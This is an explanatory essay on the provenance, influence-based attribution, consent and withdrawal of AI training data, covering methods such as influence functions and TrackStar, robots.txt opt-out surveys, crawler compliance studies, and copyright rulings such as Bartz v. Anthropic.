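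Even "source" is ambiguous when text appears on many sites. Suppose two other websites copied the nurse's advice and a crawler found only one of the copies. A record with that site's address would show where the crawler got the text but not where it originated, so a full record needs both. Huang and colleagues' method of following the earliest match helps, but the earliest copy in their pool of datasets may not be the original.

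Developers can make this worse when they delete duplicates, because they may keep the copy without the nurse's name. An exact hash may not connect the copies either, since changing one character changes the hash. Duplicates also remain in datasets that developers have built from other datasets. Li and colleagues found that one of these, open-instruct-v1, had a redundancy rate of 46% because its makers had included both a dataset and a larger one that already contained it. The same item can then have two histories and perhaps two licences.

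The provenance of synthetic data includes the software that generated it. In *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, Chang and Zhu (2026) audited 113 synthetic recordings, made by their own company, of Japanese care staff handing over to colleagues. They could match every recording to its transcript and notes, but could not establish exactly which software had made it. The logs contained general model names, which can refer to different versions over time, and omitted the speech software's version for each clip. They recommend recording the version of the generating model, the prompt, the settings and the code. This was a small audit of one pipeline, but the omission is easy to make and impossible to correct later if nobody kept the version numbers.

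Even with all these details, a record cannot trace text past the model that generated it if the model's developer has not disclosed its training data. Hohensinner and colleagues describe this as a second layer of unknown sources. A truthful record can then only name the model and its version, and mark the sources behind it as unknown. The terms that apply to generated text can also be unclear. In the Data Provenance Initiative's preprint, OpenAI's terms of use were the second most common "licence", at 12.3%, because so many datasets contained text from its models. Those terms forbid using the outputs to build competing models, but it is disputed whether they bind someone who only downloaded the text.

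### A reason to keep web addresses

Developers themselves may find some of this information useful. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Tianyu Gao and colleagues put each document's web address before its text during most of pretraining, then finished with plain text so that the model would also work without addresses. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way used a third less data than one trained in the usual way and did as well on later tests. A plausible explanation is that the address helps the model learn to make different predictions for an encyclopedia than for a joke site.

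A saving of that size would be worth far more to a developer than storing the addresses would cost. But crawls already come with addresses, and the method needs nothing else from the record. Gao and colleagues found that scrambled addresses worked about as well as real ones, which suggests that addresses help only by marking which documents belong together. A developer could get the whole benefit without knowing who wrote a page or what terms apply to it.

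## What attribution means and how far it can be measured

Even a perfect provenance record would not show whether the nurse's forum post changed anything the model does. "Attribution" can mean credit (naming the people whose work a developer used), influence estimation (measuring how much their data changed a model or an output), or citation (pointing to a source that supports an output, as a footnote does).

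*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) uses "attribution" broadly, for any acknowledgement that a model used a work to produce an output. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes citation, which it calls "corroborative" attribution, from influence, which it calls "contributive" attribution.

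The nurse's post could have credit, a citation or influence without the other two. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the drug interaction in the post. The post has only credit if the developer lists the nurse as a contributor, but the answer has no link and hundreds of other pages gave the same warning. It has only a citation if it was never in the training data, and the chatbot finds it through a web search and links to it without naming the nurse. If the post was the only page in the training data about a rare interaction, it may have determined the answer, but it has only influence if the chatbot links to the manufacturer's leaflet instead and the developer names nobody.

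A link is therefore poor evidence of where a model learned something. Finding that out requires influence estimation, which is much harder.

### From retraining to a formula

The most direct way to measure the post's influence is to train the model twice, once with the post and once without it, and compare the answers. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining. Measuring every document this way would take one extra training run per document. Training also involves random choices, so two runs on the same data can produce different models, and a single comparison may show mostly noise.

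Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula in essentially this form:

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training item and q is the query, the output under study. L is the loss, a number for how badly the model predicts a piece of text. The gradient ∇L lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The Hessian H is a table of how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The ᵀ turns the first gradient from a column into a row, so that the product is a single number. The gradients and the Hessian are computed at the finished model's parameters.

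The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇L(z) gives the direction in which the parameters would move if the developer removed the item. H⁻¹ determines how far they would move, which is further where the loss is flat. ∇L(q) then gives the effect of that move on the query's loss. Dividing the score by n, the number of training items, estimates how much the query's loss would rise after the removal, so a positive score means that the item helped.

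In a simple example, a model has one parameter, θ, which is its estimate of how many hours a drug stays in the blood. It is trained on ten posts, nine of which give 5 hours and one 15. With a loss of ½(θ − value)², training sets θ to the average, 6. The true figure is 8, so the loss on the query is ½(6 − 8)² = 2. The gradient is θ minus the value, which is −9 for the post that gives 15 and −2 for the query. The Hessian is 1. The influence of the post is therefore (−2) × 1 × (−9) = 18, and dividing by ten gives a predicted rise of 1.8 in the query's loss if the post is removed.

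Retraining without the post gives a guess of 5 and a loss of 4.5, a rise of 2.5. The formula gives the right sign but underestimates the rise, because it is accurate only for tiny changes to the data, and removing one post in ten is a larger change.

The problems are worse for large neural networks. The formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. The usual mathematical fixes make the formula computable, but Sindlinger and colleagues note that they also change what it estimates, so the result may no longer match what leave-one-out retraining would give.

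### Making the formula affordable

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian would have 64 quintillion entries, so nobody computes it in full. The crudest shortcut is to ignore curvature and check only whether the two gradients point the same way. TRAK (2023) multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to shrink it to perhaps a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. It then treats the network as approximately linear and corrects for curvature in the smaller space. K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC instead approximate each layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices.

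These shortcuts have made it possible to compute influence scores for real pretraining data. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduced TrackStar, which scored 365 million passages, totalling 160 billion tokens, for models of up to 8 billion parameters. The compute it needs grows in proportion to the size of the model and of the dataset. *Influcoder* (2026) aims to reduce the compute further by training a small model to imitate influence rankings.

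Most of these methods need at least one extra pass through the training data after training. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) avoids this by saving compressed gradients that training computes anyway and normally throws away. In fine-tuning runs on one type of chip, Traceprop added 2.6% to training time for a model with 1 billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. The fastest version of another tool, LogIX, added 10.7% and 27.0%.

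Traceprop also stores the source file with each gradient, so in principle a developer could trace an answer to the training items that influenced it, and then to their provenance records. Nautiyal has tested this link only on tables of data, such as loan records. Traceprop's first choice for the source table that mattered most to a prediction was right 48% to 67% of the time on four datasets, and it beat a simpler method by 4 to 16 percentage points on three of them. These results can't yet be used to find an individual such as the nurse.

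### How accurate the scores are

Nautiyal also tested the scores by retraining a tiny language model on hundreds of random subsets of its data and comparing the results with Traceprop's predictions. The correlation was 0.64, about the same as for LogIX. On a model with 160 million parameters, which is still very small, the best correlation for any method was about 0.07, and the differences between methods could not be distinguished from noise. Nautiyal's explanation is that a pretrained model already has most of the abilities it needs, so it barely depends on any one fine-tuning example.

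In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them and EK-FAC 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the question reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. Keyword search did well throughout, though the invented names made that easy.

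Attribution is difficult partly because only a few words in a document state the fact, and the usual methods average over all the words. The usual loss function also makes those few words harder to detect once the model has learned the fact well. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct word, the gradient of this loss is (1 − p) times the gradient of an alternative called negative log-odds. When p is 0.99, the usual gradient is only a hundredth of the alternative's.

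Yu and colleagues switched to the alternative loss and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. This raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In an older test that uses retraining, removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest cut the model's accuracy by 40% with the alternative loss, compared with 8% before. These are large gains for a simple change, so today's error rates may fall. But the invented facts had one-token answers, and the main set of comparisons took about 2,400 GPU-hours.

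Sindlinger and colleagues ran the hardest test for pretraining data. They trained small models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, removed every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical pattern or fact, retrained, and kept the cases in which the model had lost the corresponding ability. They then checked whether the ten sentences each attribution method ranked as most influential for a query contained the pattern or fact. With the best method, 30% to 86% of these sentences contained the pattern, depending on which of four grammatical patterns was tested. For facts, the share was at most 35% on one collection of texts and 26% on Wikipedia. Reproducing the experiments would take about 730 GPU-hours, even with such small models.

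When researchers used K-FAC to find the Wikipedia sentences behind facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and just 19% mentioned both. Sentences with one name are not necessarily mistakes, because a model can learn something about Paris from a sentence that never mentions France. But a payment scheme based on these rankings would pay many people who never stated the fact, which is why Sindlinger and colleagues warn of "unfair compensation".

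The problem persists in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Different methods can also give different rankings. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A developer in a dispute over payment would have reason to do this.

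### Training a model to name its sources

In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid these calculations by training models to report their own sources. They gave each training dataset a tag, then taught two 8-billion-parameter models to add the right tag to an answer whenever the prompt began with a debugging marker. On new questions from five datasets, the tags were right about 96% of the time.

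Choosing among five datasets is much easier than finding one document among millions, particularly when one dataset contains medical conversations and another contains questions about invented authors. A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters was right 98% to 99% of the time, so a correct tag may only mean that an answer resembles a dataset. Some evidence suggests that DebugLM's tags reflect more than resemblance. They remained accurate when answers had to be a single letter, while the outside methods did far worse, and DebugLM could also distinguish 199 authors within one dataset. However, Mo and colleagues marked a tag as correct if it matched the dataset the question came from. They did not score it by retraining the model without that dataset, so the tags don't measure influence.

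The developer must also know the source of every item before training starts, and can't add the method to a finished model. It is unclear whether the method would work with millions of tags. Mo and colleagues also point out that someone could train a model to give false tags. At best, the nurse could get a tag that named the forum.

### Why one document counts for so little

If the drug example had 1,000 posts, of which 900 said 5 hours and 100 said 15, the average would still be 6. Removing one of the posts that say 15 would now raise the loss by only 0.018, while removing all 100 would raise it by 2.5. The 100 separate effects add up to about 1.8, so the individual scores don't account for the whole effect of the group. Matlin and colleagues make the same point about language models.

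The mismatch is more extreme when any one of several documents would be enough to teach the model a fact. If 50 pages state the same fact and the model would learn it from 49, removing any one page has no effect, although together the pages are the only reason the model knows the fact. A scheme that paid people for the effect of removing their page would pay none of them. Shapley values, an idea from game theory, avoid this by averaging the effect of adding a page to every possible combination of the others. Here each page would get an equal share. But 50 pages have about a quadrillion combinations, so a developer would have to approximate these values too.

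Random variation between training runs can also hide a small effect. Suppose removing a document changes the loss by 0.0001, and the loss has a standard deviation of 0.001 between runs. To detect the difference at two standard errors, a developer would need about 800 runs with the document and 800 without it. If 1,000 such documents together had 1,000 times the effect, one run of each kind would be enough.

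Experiments that remove groups of examples find larger effects. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences with words like "anymore" in their proper negative contexts, their largest model's accuracy on that pattern fell from 86% to 54%, close to guessing. The results for facts were less clear. The Wikipedia model knew roughly 660 of the facts that its training data supported. It lost 261 of them when the sentences linking the two names in a fact were removed, along with many that mentioned only one. The filter probably missed some sentences, and the model may also have inferred some answers from related facts.

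A document is also sometimes the wrong unit for measuring influence. Matlin and colleagues discuss an experiment on toxic language in which dropping the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced a small model's toxicity by at most a tenth. Suppressing particular clusters of words, about 2% of the tokens, reduced it by a factor of 4 to 10. An author's share would therefore depend on whether the developer scored documents or words.

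All this makes influence a poor basis for paying individuals. Even a $100 million pool, divided equally among the 365 million passages that TrackStar scored, would pay only 27 cents per passage. Paying a forum or a publisher for a large collection is more practical, because a developer can train small models with and without the collection and compare them. The forum would then have to decide how to share the money, and influence scores would not help much with that.

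Some payments don't require influence estimates. Wührl and colleagues suggest that blanket licences could cover some of contributors' financial interests without tracing each output. But reputation depends on being named, so a nurse who wants recognition as an expert wouldn't get it from a lump sum paid to a forum.

Payment is also simpler when a chatbot looks up a page while answering, because software can log the request. Panchigar, Rush and Canabarro (2026), in *Sovereign Context Protocol*, propose dividing revenue according to such logs, paying more for longer extracts and for some types of request. Their tests used ten invented creators and measured speed, not whether the shares were fair. A log shows that the model received a page, but the page may have contributed nothing to the answer. The log also leaves out everything the model learned in training.

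### Letting owners choose which answers their data supports

Owners might care less about measuring their data's influence on a model if they could switch it off. *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, a NeurIPS 2025 position paper by OpenMined, a privacy technology organisation, argues that many owners withhold data because they must support either every use of a model or none. A hospital, for example, might be happy to help with diagnoses but not with advertising. Under what OpenMined calls attribution-based control, the hospital could choose which predictions its data supports, and users could choose which sources to rely on.

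Ordinary training makes this impossible because it adds the effects of all the data together in the same parameters. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 7 can't tell whether they were 1 and 6 or 2 and 5. OpenMined therefore wants to keep knowledge from different sources in separate parts of a model. This approach assumes that a network can separate common knowledge, such as grammar, from knowledge specific to a source, divide the specific knowledge by source, and combine the parts efficiently. OpenMined acknowledges that all three assumptions still need testing.

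In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence that a model can divide knowledge by source and recombine it, at least for large collections. They started with a model trained on public web text. For each of seven other collections, including news, code and Reddit posts, they trained a separate module alongside a frozen copy of the public model, so that the modules would work together later. A router chose which modules to use for each token. The largest combined model had 37 billion parameters and scored on average 41% better than the public model across 31 tasks. It also beat a standard model of the same type trained on all the data at once, using the same amount of computing.

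An operator can withdraw a collection by removing its module, without retraining. This guarantees that the collection no longer affects the answers, as long as the public model didn't learn from the same text. Shi and colleagues designed their collections not to overlap, but on the web people often copy posts elsewhere. The control also works only for whole collections. A module has billions of parameters, so the nurse can't have a separate one and would have to accept the forum's choice.

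The evidence that a network can separate common from specific knowledge is weaker. OpenMined suggests using differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single source can affect the result much. What the network still learns despite the noise should be common knowledge. OpenMined's evidence includes results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where one private method reduced accuracy from 98.3% to 90% and a later one only from 99.2% to 98.5%. Results on digits are little help in judging whether the method could separate medical knowledge from English grammar. FlexOlmo doesn't test this either, since it treats public web text as common to everyone.

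Retrieval offers finer control because, when a model looks up facts in an outside database, an owner can withdraw a single document from that database. However, the model still relies on its training data for general abilities, and the people who wrote that data can't withdraw their work in the same way.

Anyone with all of FlexOlmo's modules can turn them on or off, so data owners have to trust the operator. To address this, OpenMined proposes that data stay with its owners and that models query it over a network, with encryption enforcing the owners' choices. It supports this proposal with separate results for the component techniques but doesn't test a complete system.

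### What evaluation could supply

Evaluators are best placed to credit the people who contribute to their own evaluations, because they can already name them. But credit for scraped text depends on records that evaluation does not create.

Evaluators can also check citations without access to the training data, by opening the linked page and seeing whether it supports the answer. Such checks would help users and might send readers to the nurse's post, but they would show nothing about what the model had learned from.

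Measuring influence requires a query, which evaluation can supply, and the training data and gradients, which the developer holds. An evaluator working inside the company could ask it to train small models with and without a forum's text and compare them on a medical benchmark. That might show roughly how much the forum's text contributes, but not how much the nurse's post does. It also would not make the developer's use of the post acceptable to the nurse. Matlin and colleagues write that a measured contribution "never confers permission to train on contested data".

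## What consent means and how it is recorded

Suppose the forum that published the nurse's post now sells its archive to a developer, complete with usernames, dates and terms. The provenance records would be in good order, but the nurse would not have agreed to the sale. Consent is a contributor's agreement to a stated use, and a useful record of it has four parts:

- who agreed, and whether they had the authority to do so;
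- which use they agreed to, such as display, search, training or resale;
- what they knew at the time, for instance that a model might repeat the advice without naming anyone;
- whether they can withdraw, and what happens if they do.

A platform's licence usually doesn't show that a member knowingly agreed to a particular use of their posts. A forum's terms commonly let it copy and pass on whatever members post, so it may well have the right to license the nurse's post to a developer. But the nurse had to accept those terms to post, probably didn't read them, and could hardly have foreseen in 2015 that the post would be used to train a chatbot.

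Failure to opt out is even weaker evidence of consent. Some people don't opt out because they don't mind, but others have never heard of the opt-out or can't use it. The nurse can't use it because only the forum's operator can edit the file that contains instructions for crawlers.

A developer who relies on a legal exception to use data without agreement may be acting lawfully, but a record that listed the exception as consent would be false.

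*The German Commons* (2025), which introduces 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, calls consent from the original authors "infeasible at web scale". Common tools mostly record refusals instead, and do so for whole websites.

### Robots.txt and the attempts to replace it

The main tool is robots.txt, a plain text file that dates from 1994 and sits at a fixed address on each site. The site's operator uses it to list crawlers by name and the pages each should avoid. The forum could write "User-agent: GPTBot" and, on the next line, "Disallow: /" to ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay off the whole site, while still allowing Google's search crawler.

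A site operator can use robots.txt to say which crawlers may fetch a page, but not how the text may be used. An operator who wants to allow search but refuse training can do so only if the developer uses a different crawler name for each. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) points out that compliance is voluntary and that the file covers only direct scraping. If another site has copied a post, a crawler can take it from there.

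*terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a protocol for both permission and payment, adds that a small site may have to choose between allowing AI training and becoming hard to find. A site that allows training under that pressure has consented, but not very freely.

Newer formats let site operators state how their content may be used. TDMRep lets an operator reserve rights in a separate file, in a page's code or in the headers sent with the page. In 2025 Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many sites, introduced Content Signals, lines in robots.txt such as "ai-train=no".

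The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has been trying to agree on a common vocabulary. Its *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reports that a working group began in January 2025 and hoped to finish by September. The final review failed, and in November the group was effectively "back to square one", according to a meeting summary from IETF (2025).

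The August 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) has only two categories, training and search. An operator could write "train-ai=n, search=y". Software must treat a missing preference as "unknown", and if two statements conflict, the stricter one normally applies.

This is better than treating silence as a yes. However, the draft lets recipients treat "unknown" as permission and ignore a refusal, and the group has not reached consensus on it. A preference in robots.txt also would not show whether the forum had asked the nurse because, as Keller and Thomson warn, it implies only that the preference came from the server.

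### Contracts and data protection law

Terms of service can express much finer distinctions, such as permission for research but not for competing products. Most crawlers can't act on such terms, though, and people often dispute whether a company accepts a site's terms just by copying its pages. Contracts work better when the two sides know each other. A company that pays a doctor to write test questions can list every intended use and get the doctor's signature.

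Data protection law has the fullest definition of consent. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. These requirements cover all four parts of the definition above. But the law protects only personal data, such as the nurse's name or a story about an identifiable patient, so it does not cover drug advice that identifies no one.

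*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) explains that consent is only one of the GDPR's six lawful bases for using personal data. Another is "legitimate interests", which a company can claim without asking people first. Meta relied on it in 2025 when it began training on European users' public posts, and gave users a form to object. India's data protection act of 2023 also allows some "legitimate uses" without consent.

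### How many sites refuse

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known measurement, though it is now more than two years old. It audited 14,000 web domains behind three public training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The sample combined the sites that supplied the most text with 10,000 others chosen at random. The audit used archived copies to track each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

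Text counted as restricted if its site completely barred at least one of several crawlers run by AI developers or web archives. By that measure, about 1% of the tokens in the three datasets were restricted in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% in April 2024. For the largest sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. News sites accounted for much of the increase. Terms of service restricted the use of about 45% of the text in C4.

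The audit also found signs that robots.txt was a poor record of what site owners wanted. Among C4's largest sources, sites with 25.9% of the text barred OpenAI's crawlers, while sites with 4.1% barred Meta's. Most owners probably blocked the crawlers they knew of, rather than deliberately favoring Meta. Also, 4.5% of sites barred two crawler names that Anthropic says are not its own, but did not bar its actual crawler. Longpre and colleagues explicitly declined to treat the earlier absence of restrictions as consent.

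Later figures vary widely with the choice of sites. According to *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) by Zyte, which sells scraping services, 12.7% of top sites block AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% block all bots. For *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read the files of 569 start-ups in October 2026 and found that only 3.2% blocked a training crawler, while 82.1% named no AI crawler at all. Start-ups want attention, and the researchers' company sells measurements of visibility in AI answers.

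The largest recent count, in Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), is much closer to a census. It covered 3.4 million sites in Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary. The share of sites that had opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Popular sites opted out far more often. Among German sites that rank in the world's 10,000 most visited, 31.3% had done so.

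Lawenda also worked out who had set each opt-out by matching the files to web companies' templates. In the Czech Republic, 78% of the opt-outs came from one template, belonging to the online shop platform Shoptet. Around late August 2026, Shoptet began adding a refusal of AI training unless the shop's owner changed the setting. Without that template, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84%. Across the five countries, opt-outs that platforms switch on by default appeared on 60% to 95% of their sites, compared with at most 2.1% for those that owners must switch on themselves.

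Lawenda calls this "delegated consent". Shoptet's customers may be glad of the protection, but the file doesn't show that they chose it. On the many sites whose platforms have no such default, the lack of an opt-out doesn't show a choice either. Both kinds of record would be more informative if they identified who had set the preference.

Counts of opt-outs based on Common Crawl are also too low, because that archive leaves out sites that block its crawler. Lawenda found that 4.30% of sites in a random sample from the Slovak domain registry had opted out, compared with 2.94% on the list from Common Crawl.

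### Whether crawlers comply

The large developers' training crawlers have mostly obeyed robots.txt in tests. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tested four increasingly strict versions of the file on a busy university site, each for two weeks. Under a complete ban, a compliant bot should request only robots.txt itself, and OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot did so. But only 3% of requests from ByteDance's Bytespider complied, and 1% of those from headless browsers, which scrapers often use without identifying themselves.

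Compliance fell under a more complicated rule that allowed access to only one directory. ClaudeBot still complied fully, but just 31% of GPTBot's requests did. Only 4% of requests from Apple's crawler complied with the complete ban, possibly because Apple's published policy is to follow the rules for Google's crawler when a file doesn't mention Apple's, and the test file allowed Google's crawler.

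*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reported that seven crawlers, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, followed robots.txt, while Bytespider fetched the file but did not follow it. Of 23 third-party crawlers, 20 never fetched the file.

The higher violation rates in the news mostly concern bots other than training crawlers. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that 13.26% of all AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. PPC Land (2026) reported from TollBit's data that about 15% of identified page-fetching agents in Europe had reached forbidden pages in the first half of 2026. Those agents look up pages to answer users' questions and don't collect training data. TollBit also sells licensing and bot monitoring, so it benefits from concern about violations.

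Even if a developer's crawler skips a text whose owner has refused consent, the text can still end up in the model's training data. The developer may have an older copy, buy a dataset that includes the text, or find it on another site.

### The case that training needs no consent

Many developers and some legal scholars think the focus on permission is misplaced. People learn from books and websites without asking the authors, and copyright protects the way an author expresses something, not the facts or ideas. Search engines copied the web for decades without individual agreements. On this view, everyone should be free to learn from the nurse's warning about a drug, and the law should apply only if a model reproduces someone's text.

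The argument is strongest for facts that appear in thousands of places and weaker when a developer buys or copies a specialist's work to build a competing product. US courts have drawn a roughly similar distinction.

The United States has no specific exception for AI training. Courts apply the fair-use doctrine, which weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it someone copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, compares two rulings that came out differently:

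| Case | Ruling | What mattered |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, February 2025 | Not fair use | The use was commercial and not transformative, and a market for licensing such data existed |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, June 2025 | Fair use for training on lawfully obtained books, but not for acquiring and keeping pirated copies | How Anthropic had obtained each copy |

Ross had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a rival legal search tool, which was not a generative model. Anthropic later settled the authors' claims over the pirated copies. Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, mainly because the authors suing Meta had presented too little evidence of harm to their market. The judge still thought training on protected works without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances.

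The US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that training does not automatically count as fair use, and Kochetkov still considers the doctrine unsettled. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026), from a bulletin for a group that represents rights holders, counted eight new AI copyright lawsuits that month.

The *Bartz* ruling favours developers who don't want to ask for consent, but it also gives them a reason to keep provenance records, because a developer using the fair use defence has to show that it obtained the books lawfully.

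Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns), unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. For online material, the reservation should be machine-readable. A separate exception lets research organisations and cultural institutions copy works for scientific research, with no opt-out for rights holders. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect reservations.

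Several basic points are still in dispute. Lawenda describes a Dutch ruling that a robots.txt file naming only some AI crawlers was not enough to opt out, and German courts have disagreed over whether an ordinary sentence on a website can count as an opt-out. A Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Article 4 applies to training a language model, and the case was still pending in October 2026. It is also unclear whether a platform's default setting is a valid decision by the rights holder, and if it isn't, most Czech opt-outs could be invalid.

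Even a valid opt-out is hard to enforce. As Kochetkov notes, rights holders can't inspect training data to see whether a developer complied. None of the 40 laws, rulings and policy documents in Kochetkov's study creates a general duty to tell authors that a developer has used their work.

### The economic case for open access

If developers had to get permission before using data, much of the cost would come from finding and negotiating with people, not from paying them. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, argues that such a rule would give so many people a veto that nobody could use the data effectively, a problem economists call the tragedy of the anticommons. Companies could also move to countries with looser rules.

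In Biga's central scenario, data mining without restrictions could add €1.2 trillion to the EU's GDP by 2035. The present opt-out would preserve €942 billion of this compared with a rule requiring prior permission, and the other €258 billion would be lost because creators can refuse. Meta funded the study, and the Lisbon Council, a think tank, published it.

The point about transaction costs is convincing regardless of who funded it, because nobody could negotiate separately with everyone who has posted on a forum. The euro figures are much less certain, because they depend on the assumption that a permission rule would substantially slow AI development. Collective licences could reduce the cost of getting permission. British authors' and publishers' organisations are developing one for AI training, under which developers would pay through a single body. A permission rule would also do less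 damage if developers could train good models on data they already have permission to use.

### What models lose without unlicensed text

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes the most direct test, which drew on an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. Two 7-billion-parameter models, trained on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens of this text, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar budgets. The Llama models date from 2023, and developers have since found much better ways to select web text.

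*Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compares datasets under equal conditions and against stronger competition. Two openly licensed collections, one of them the Common Pile models' training data, did worse at every scale than all the carefully filtered datasets with mixed or unspecified licences. A third, MixtureVitae, nearly caught up. These are the scores of models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1:

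| Test | MixtureVitae (permissive) | FineWeb-Edu (filtered web text) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Average of nine other tests | 0.59 | 0.64 |

These figures imply an overall average of about 0.56 for MixtureVitae and 0.57 for FineWeb-Edu. The averages are close only because the MixtureVitae model did much better on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. On the other nine tests, it was five percentage points behind. Guessing would score 0.25 on MMLU and 0.20 on CommonsenseQA, so the FineWeb-Edu model had barely learned to do either test. Both reward training on text that resembles questions and instructions, which a developer could add to any dataset.

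A loss of that size is real but modest, and it depends heavily on how researchers choose and mix the data. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* concludes that licensing status alone doesn't predict performance. But these models are very small by current standards, and the experiments don't show whether there is enough permitted text to train a leading model, which may need far more text and more specialised knowledge.

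Calling this text "permitted" also overstates the consent behind some of it. Many public-domain authors are dead. A blogger who chose an open licence in 2010 agreed to reuse but probably wasn't thinking of AI, and some licence labels are wrong. Using openly licensed data does more to solve the developer's legal problem than to establish consent.

### A doctor's test questions

Evaluators at least know whom to ask for consent, but that is not enough. Suppose an evaluation company pays a doctor to write 50 questions and answers about drug doses. The contract gives the company the copyright and describes the purpose as "testing AI models". The company publishes the test under an open licence that allows any reuse with credit. A year later, a developer trains a model on it and a data broker adds it to a collection for sale.

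| Use | Permission from the company | Consent from the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Yes | Yes, the contract names it |
| Publication | Yes, as copyright owner | Only if the company explained that it would publish the test |
| Training | Yes, through the open licence | No |
| Resale | Yes, if the broker gives the required credit | No |

Everyone in this story may have acted lawfully, but the doctor clearly consented to only one of the four uses. The doctor might have asked for more money or refused if they had known the answers would also train a commercial product. If a question describes a real, identifiable patient, neither the doctor nor the company can consent on the patient's behalf.

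If the company had instead chosen a licence that forbids commercial use, the developer would also lack permission, but might still claim fair use in the United States. In the EU, the developer could rely on the mining exception unless the company had made a valid reservation. Because a refusal doesn't always prevent training, a record should list permission and legal basis separately.

For future tests, the company could easily list the four uses in the contract as separate choices, each with its own price, and publish the doctor's choices with the test. If developers later train on old tests and keep the records, as Vincent hopes, those records will show consent to training only if someone asked for it when the doctor wrote the questions. A doctor who depends on the work may not feel free to refuse, but would at least know what the company planned.

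### Why withdrawal is hard after training

Now suppose the doctor did agree to training but later changes their mind. The company can take down the test and ask the developer to leave it out of future models. It can't recall copies that others have downloaded. If it used a Creative Commons licence, those people can keep using their copies because such licences are irrevocable. Changing robots.txt would affect only later visits by crawlers.

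Existing models are harder to fix, because the doctor's 50 questions aren't stored in a separate set of parameters that someone could delete. The only sure way to remove their effect is to retrain the model from the last point before they were used. If they were in the pretraining data, that could mean repeating almost the whole run for one person, at enormous cost.

"Machine unlearning" methods are meant to avoid this by training the finished model a little further so that it no longer produces the unwanted material. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues judged their reliability to be limited, because they often left some of the information behind or damaged other abilities. Xue's more recent attempt with OriginBlame also left some of the information behind. A filter on the model's outputs can hide the doctor's wording, but the model has still learned from it.

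FlexOlmo's removable modules would make withdrawal easier, but the developer has to choose such a design before training. Even then, other developers may have trained new models on the original model's outputs, and anyone who downloaded a model with public parameters can keep running the old version.

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier use of the data unlawful, though a person may be able to ask for erasure. A consent form for training should therefore state how long the doctor has to withdraw before the next training run starts, and that models already trained will probably stay as they are.

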